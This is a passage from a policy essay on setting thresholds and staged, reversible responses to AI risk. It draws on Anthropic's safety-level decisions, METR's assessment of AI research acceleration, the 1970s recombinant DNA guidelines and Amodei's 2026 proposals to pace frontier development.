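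These are good reasons not to treat missing evidence as reassurance, but they are not evidence of danger. The historical examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, all cases where the danger proved real. A company would probably ask for more evidence whether or not the danger was real, so its request doesn't help us judge whether it is.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Process rules include requirements to register large models and report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. The threshold formula supports this. If a registration rule covers a harmless model, its developer does some needless paperwork,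 so *C* is small and even a low probability of danger justifies the rule.

They list 15 such measures. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. Bommasani and colleagues also thought a register of capable models might help, so the two groups disagree less about whether to gather evidence than about how soon to require developers to provide it.

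In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The three now call AI transformative, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which they consider resilience the most neglected.

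Resilience is especially useful when alarms may be false, because much of the work helps even if a given warning is wrong. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from human hackers whether or not a new AI model threatens it. Officials can therefore begin before anyone has settled how dangerous that model is. But general protection can be expensive, as the Y2K repairs were, and slow, as the backlog of flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview showed. It also works better against hacking, where organisations can restore their systems, than against a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

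### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy requires Anthropic to add safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it.

In May 2025 this rule led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had used before. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on key tests, and the company could no longer rule out the need. In one Anthropic trial, help from Opus 4 raised people's scores on laboratory protocols 1.82-fold, according to Anterola and colleagues, who note that the trials were small and came without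 margins of error. Anthropic treated a twofold rise as a sign of concern, so the result was too close to settle the matter. OpenAI later made a similar decision about GPT-5, applying its "High" level for biological risk without definitive evidence that the model met it.

The previous standard involved training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their files from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to stop sophisticated attackers, though not governments. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that it included limits on data leaving the company's network. The decision required engineering work, caused staff some inconvenience and may have blocked some legitimate scientific requests. Customers still got the model, so *C* was probably far smaller than if Anthropic had withheld it, which makes the precaution easy to defend even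 if the danger was improbable.

### The AI research threshold of November 2026

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models improve faster than people can test them or prepare defences. As worded in April 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

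METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

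On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's estimate supports the declaration but does not prove that overall progress had doubled. Success on well-specified tasks is easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

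A threshold for action that includes expected progress will raise more false alarms than one based only on observed progress, since some forecasts turn out wrong. The earlier warning may justify the extra false alarms, because faster research would leave less time to prepare once the evidence was clear.

The declaration did not in itself withdraw or delay a model. Its drawbacks are any extra precautions that follow and a loss of credibility if the expected acceleration never comes. It may even have helped the company, since investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. That possible incentive makes METR's outside assessment more valuable.

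### Capability, estimated risk and incidents

A threshold for action can be based on what a model can do, on an estimate of the harm it will cause, or on harm that has already happened.

| Type of threshold | Trigger | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model passes a test of dangerous ability | Many, since ability alone does not cause harm | Few, if the tests are good |
| Estimated risk | Expected harm exceeds a set limit | Fewer in principle, but sensitive to the inputs | Depends on the inputs |
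| Incident | Somebody suffers harm | Fewest | Most, including any first catastrophe |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows that most companies use capability thresholds for hacking. Amazon's, for example, applies to a model that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Meta starts from an outcome, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause it. The paper recommends estimating the risk with a Bayesian network, a model of linked causes whose probabilities analysts can update as evidence arrives.

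Capability thresholds tend to produce the most false alarms because an ability is only one of the things needed to cause harm. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at the planning stage and a 10% chance at each of the other five. A model that guaranteed success at planning would do very well on a test of knowledge, but it would raise the chance of a complete attack only from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000. This could still matter if many people tried, and Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories are weakening the physical barriers at the other stages.

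Requiring developers to rule a danger out, as Anthropic's policy does, produces still more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that tests can clear half of the safe models and none of the dangerous ones. Developers would then put safeguards on 55 models, 45 of which did not need them. About 82% of the alarms would be false, but every dangerous model would have safeguards. That many false alarms is worth accepting when the safeguards impose little burden, but not when they keep a useful product off the market.

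A risk estimate can avoid some of these errors by accounting for who has access to a model, how well its safeguards work and what attackers could do without it. But it can also introduce new errors. Anterola and colleagues calculate that unrestricted public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, which they take from a Californian law. That reference level is only 0.2% of their estimate for all cybercrime, far less than the uncertainty in that estimate.

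Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from ordinary fraud and malware, and the calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI. Even if better defences eliminated that portion, about $18 billion would remain. But Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They calculate that even public access with strong safeguards was too risky for the most advanced models in June 2026, so a threshold based on estimated risk can be stricter than the ones companies use.

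Incident thresholds produce the fewest false alarms because the harm has already occurred. They suit limited, frequent harms such as fraud, where early cases can guide a response that protects later victims. But people can misread even a real incident, as Anthropic did in its July account of the test break-ins.

### Proposals for common thresholds

Companies' different thresholds had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for hacking, so it added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. GPT-5.5 had completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with 6 of 10, up from 3 in the institute's first report. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, because it had dropped that category from its policy in February. It still restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted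 GPT-5.5, but outsiders had no published rule against which to check that decision.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard but would let companies be stricter. For hacking, a model would need enhanced safeguards if it completed the simulated attack even once within a fixed amount of computing. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a minimum.

One proposal for AI research is to act when AI makes progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend adds as much extra progress as a year at double the trend, since (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 year's worth. By Anthropic's scores, progress between November 2025 and the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 ran at 2.66 times the trend, below the fivefold threshold. The proposed test uses only past progress, so it would raise fewer false alarms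 than Anthropic's expected-progress rule but would also give later warning.

A common minimum would reduce the pressure on each company to set its threshold too high for fear of falling behind. But a badly chosen test would cause the same false alarm or miss at every company that used it.

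## Staged and reversible responses

A badly chosen threshold does less harm if the measure it triggers is small and easy to withdraw. A staged response is a series of measures fixed in advance, each stronger than the last and tied to stronger evidence. Biologists built one in the 1970s, when they could combine DNA from different species but no one yet knew whether the results would be dangerous. They began with strict precautions and relaxed them as they learned more.

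### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1981

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned him to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg asked colleagues for their opinions and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

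Two years later, a new technique made it possible to join DNA from almost any two organisms. On 18 July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange. It asked them only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. The moratorium was voluntary, and some scientists disagreed with it, but Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed it.

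The pause lasted about seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, some 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

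| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria rigorously tested for their inability to spread |
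| Too high for existing precautions | No experiments for now |

The last group included experiments with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs. Berg and colleagues called all these assignments interim and expected to make some stricter and others looser. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and proposed annual meetings to reassess the danger. They also listed what scientists needed to find out, such as whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory and whether added DNA would help or hinder them. A year later, Russell Alexander could not get a similar list from the officials planning the swine flu campaign.

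The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, published guidelines based on the recommendations in July 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. In his memoir, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, dates the revision of the guidelines to 1976–78 and the winding down of the controversy to 1979–81. A major relaxation of the guidelines took effect in January 1979.

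Two findings supported relaxing the guidelines for research that combines DNA from different species. In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding DNA could not turn K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ. This justified lighter precautions for work with K-12 in general. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA proved far less infectious in this form than the virus itself, which justified lighter precautions for work with viral DNA. Scientists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made their own combinations seem less strange. By 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on the research.

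Grace concludes that the feared dangers were "close to non-existent", so this was a false alarm. Some scientists thought so early on. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 call but soon changed his mind. At Asilomar, he and two other leading geneticists, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, voted against the organisers' statement. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist, argued that altered bacteria would compete poorly in nature and so could not threaten the public. He was probably right, but in 1975 he had little direct evidence, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

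The moratorium delayed only some experiments, though for several years the guidelines made many others slower and more expensive. The value of the lost research is hard to estimate. But laboratories became safer. Before the controversy, biologists handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth.

The political trouble lasted longer than the pause. Fredrickson describes five years of recriminations, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Congress was too divided to pass a law. The lack of a law probably made the rules easier to relax, because the NIH could change its guidelines without waiting for legislators.

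Containment also let researchers gather evidence through experiments, such as the mouse test, that a longer moratorium would have prevented. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended the conference, asked how anyone could learn how large the danger was without experimenting and taking some minimal risk.

### When a partial measure beats full action

In the running example, full action has a false-alarm cost of 5, including damage to later warnings, and a benefit of 99 if the danger is real. Suppose officials could instead take a partial measure, such as sending a model's riskiest requests to a weaker model. Its total false-alarm cost is 0.5 and its benefit is 30. The partial measure is worth taking when

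*p* > 0.5 / (0.5 + 30) = 0.5/30.5, or about 1.6%.

Full action is better than the partial measure when its expected value is higher:

99*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 30*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 69*p* > 4.5(1 − *p*), so

*p* > 4.5 / (4.5 + 69) = 4.5/73.5, or about 6.1%.

Full action becomes better than doing nothing when the probability of danger reaches 4.8%, but the partial measure is better than full action until the probability reaches 6.1%. The warning sign in the example raised the probability to about 2.5%. At that level, the partial measure gains about 0.25 units on average, while full action loses about 2.5 units.

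The partial measure is worth more if officials use the time to gather more evidence. Suppose they run a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An alarming result would raise the probability of danger from 2.5% to about 18%, and they should then take full action. A clean result would lower it to about 0.3%, and they could withdraw the measure. Excluding the price of the test, this plan gains about 1.2 units on average, nearly five times as much as keeping the partial measure and learning nothing. That figure includes the partial measure's full false-alarm cost whenever there is no danger.

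The calculation assumes that the test result comes before the harm. If the harm comes first, the partial measure still provides its benefit of 30. Testing remains the better plan unless the harm would come first in more than about two-thirds of the cases where the danger is real.

### If-then commitments and the November 2026 proposals

AI companies already make what policy researchers call if-then commitments. A developer promises to add certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, or to hold the model back until it has them. Anthropic followed such a commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. But a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did when it dropped hacking from its policy in February 2026.

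On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed putting stages into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the five parts of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

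- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with about the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
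- Models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the result. The wait would burden the public fairly little, because it restricts only one use of a new model. If the model proves harmless, the company has lost some research time, but customers need not have lost anything.

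The wait's effect on safety is less clear. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled a wait of this length, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. The wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, though these are middle values from very wide ranges. Lifland supports the wait but thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress.

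David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that the rules are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The point about small models is weak against a law limited to frontier companies, but much stronger if the law defines the frontier by a fixed amount of computing. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he expected it to catch much smaller companies eventually. A fixed limit does cover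 more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the frontier relative to the best current models, or by making the limit expire unless they renew it. Neither would help a new company that reaches the frontier and suddenly faces the same fixed costs as its larger rivals.

### Designing the stages

A trigger works best when people on both sides can tell whether it has been met. Amodei's condition for the wait, "significantly greater capabilities", would need a test and a score. The assumptions behind a measure should also be written down. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's swine flu study, lists the assumptions behind the 1976 plan, including that one dose per person would be enough and that no liability law would be needed. Both had proved wrong by August. If officials had published the list in March, each failure would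 have been an obvious reason to reconsider.

Neustadt and Fineberg warn that expert panels tend towards groupthink and overselling. They recommend having scientists from outside the field check the reasoning and asking experienced administrators what could go wrong in practice. Asilomar had a similar weakness. Berg chose the final participants. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists, and many wanted to resume their own experiments. From 1979 the committee overseeing the NIH guidelines included people with a wider range of views.

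AI companies know their models best but also profit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Evaluators inside the companies would help only if they could report their findings to someone with the power to act on them.

*Review points and expiry dates.* Amodei's wait ends automatically, so anyone who wants to extend it has to justify the extension. The California volcano alerts worked the same way. Amodei's proposal lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially but does not mention shortening it. If several models pass through the wait without any sign of danger, an agency should be able to shorten it, as the NIH reduced its precautions.

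*Appeal.* Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models, so that decisions are not "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather have the government than the companies make them. An appeal also has to be fast. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a court case lasting months would have been useless to Anthropic and its customers. A panel could hear an appeal within days while the restriction stayed in place.

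*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they complied with every safety rule. That would help people harmed by a danger that was missed. Customers who lose a product to a false alarm would need another form of compensation, such as a refund from the government that ordered the restriction. Since paying refunds could make officials reluctant to act, the money could instead come from a fund that all frontier developers pay into.

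People under a restriction need to know what would end it. Along with his proposals, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved. The condition is tied to a specific problem, and a published score for the classifiers would let outsiders see when the company had solved it. The scale for rating jailbreaks could serve a similar purpose.

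### Where stages and reversals fail

Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), cannot be undone. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights, and an order to the developer does not affect those copies. People can also remove most of a downloaded model's safeguards. Evidence that publication is safe therefore has to come from earlier stages, when the developer still controls access.

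A partial measure may also be too weak for a danger nobody could recover from. Grace describes a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month. Precautions that halve the risk would halve the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but would delay disaster by only about a month if it could devastate civilisation. After Asilomar, biologists developed weakened bacteria that turned out to be hardier than they had believed, so this precaution would have protected people less than planned had the danger been real.

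Emergency powers can outlast their reasons, even when the law requires regular renewal. The national emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. The NIH guidelines also lasted for decades, but the NIH relaxed them substantially as evidence of safety grew. A review point is therefore more useful if officials must produce new evidence to keep a measure than if they only have to sign a renewal.

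A company that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful rival that refuses to pause. The 1974 moratorium held without a law, but it covered a small field of scientists who knew one another and depended largely on public funding. AI companies have far more money at stake. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of that month, but VandeHei and Allen report that there were still no new laws two months later.

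A national law would not bind other countries. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the proposed wait set the American laboratories back 3.5 to 5 months, as in the longer of Lifland's two delays, they would lose about 30% to 80% of that lead unless Chinese laboratories also slowed down. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks it is far too short for the delay that safety requires, and wants an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows.

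Harm can also grow faster than officials move through the stages. If an epidemic doubles every six days, infections grow about fivefold during a two-week stage that is too weak to slow it, and about 25-fold over two such stages. A plan for a fast-moving danger should let officials skip stages when strong evidence arrives, and authorise the strongest measure in advance so they do not have to negotiate it during the emergency.

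Finally, a small measure can become an excuse for not taking a larger one. Anthropic adopted its own wait as an experiment, but for only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström, who wants development to stop, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day promise is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 people to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, the delay postponed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

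The steps may still be useful as practice for longer ones. We don't know whether they will delay stronger action, but Asilomar shows how they could. Many of the scientists there hoped to avoid government regulation by regulating themselves, and no federal law followed. The lack of a law did no harm because the danger was not real. In the running example, officials who keep the partial measure after learning that the danger is real give up 69 of the 99 units that full action would have gained. They are less likely to make that mistake if the law that creates the first stage also specifies the next stage and what triggers it.
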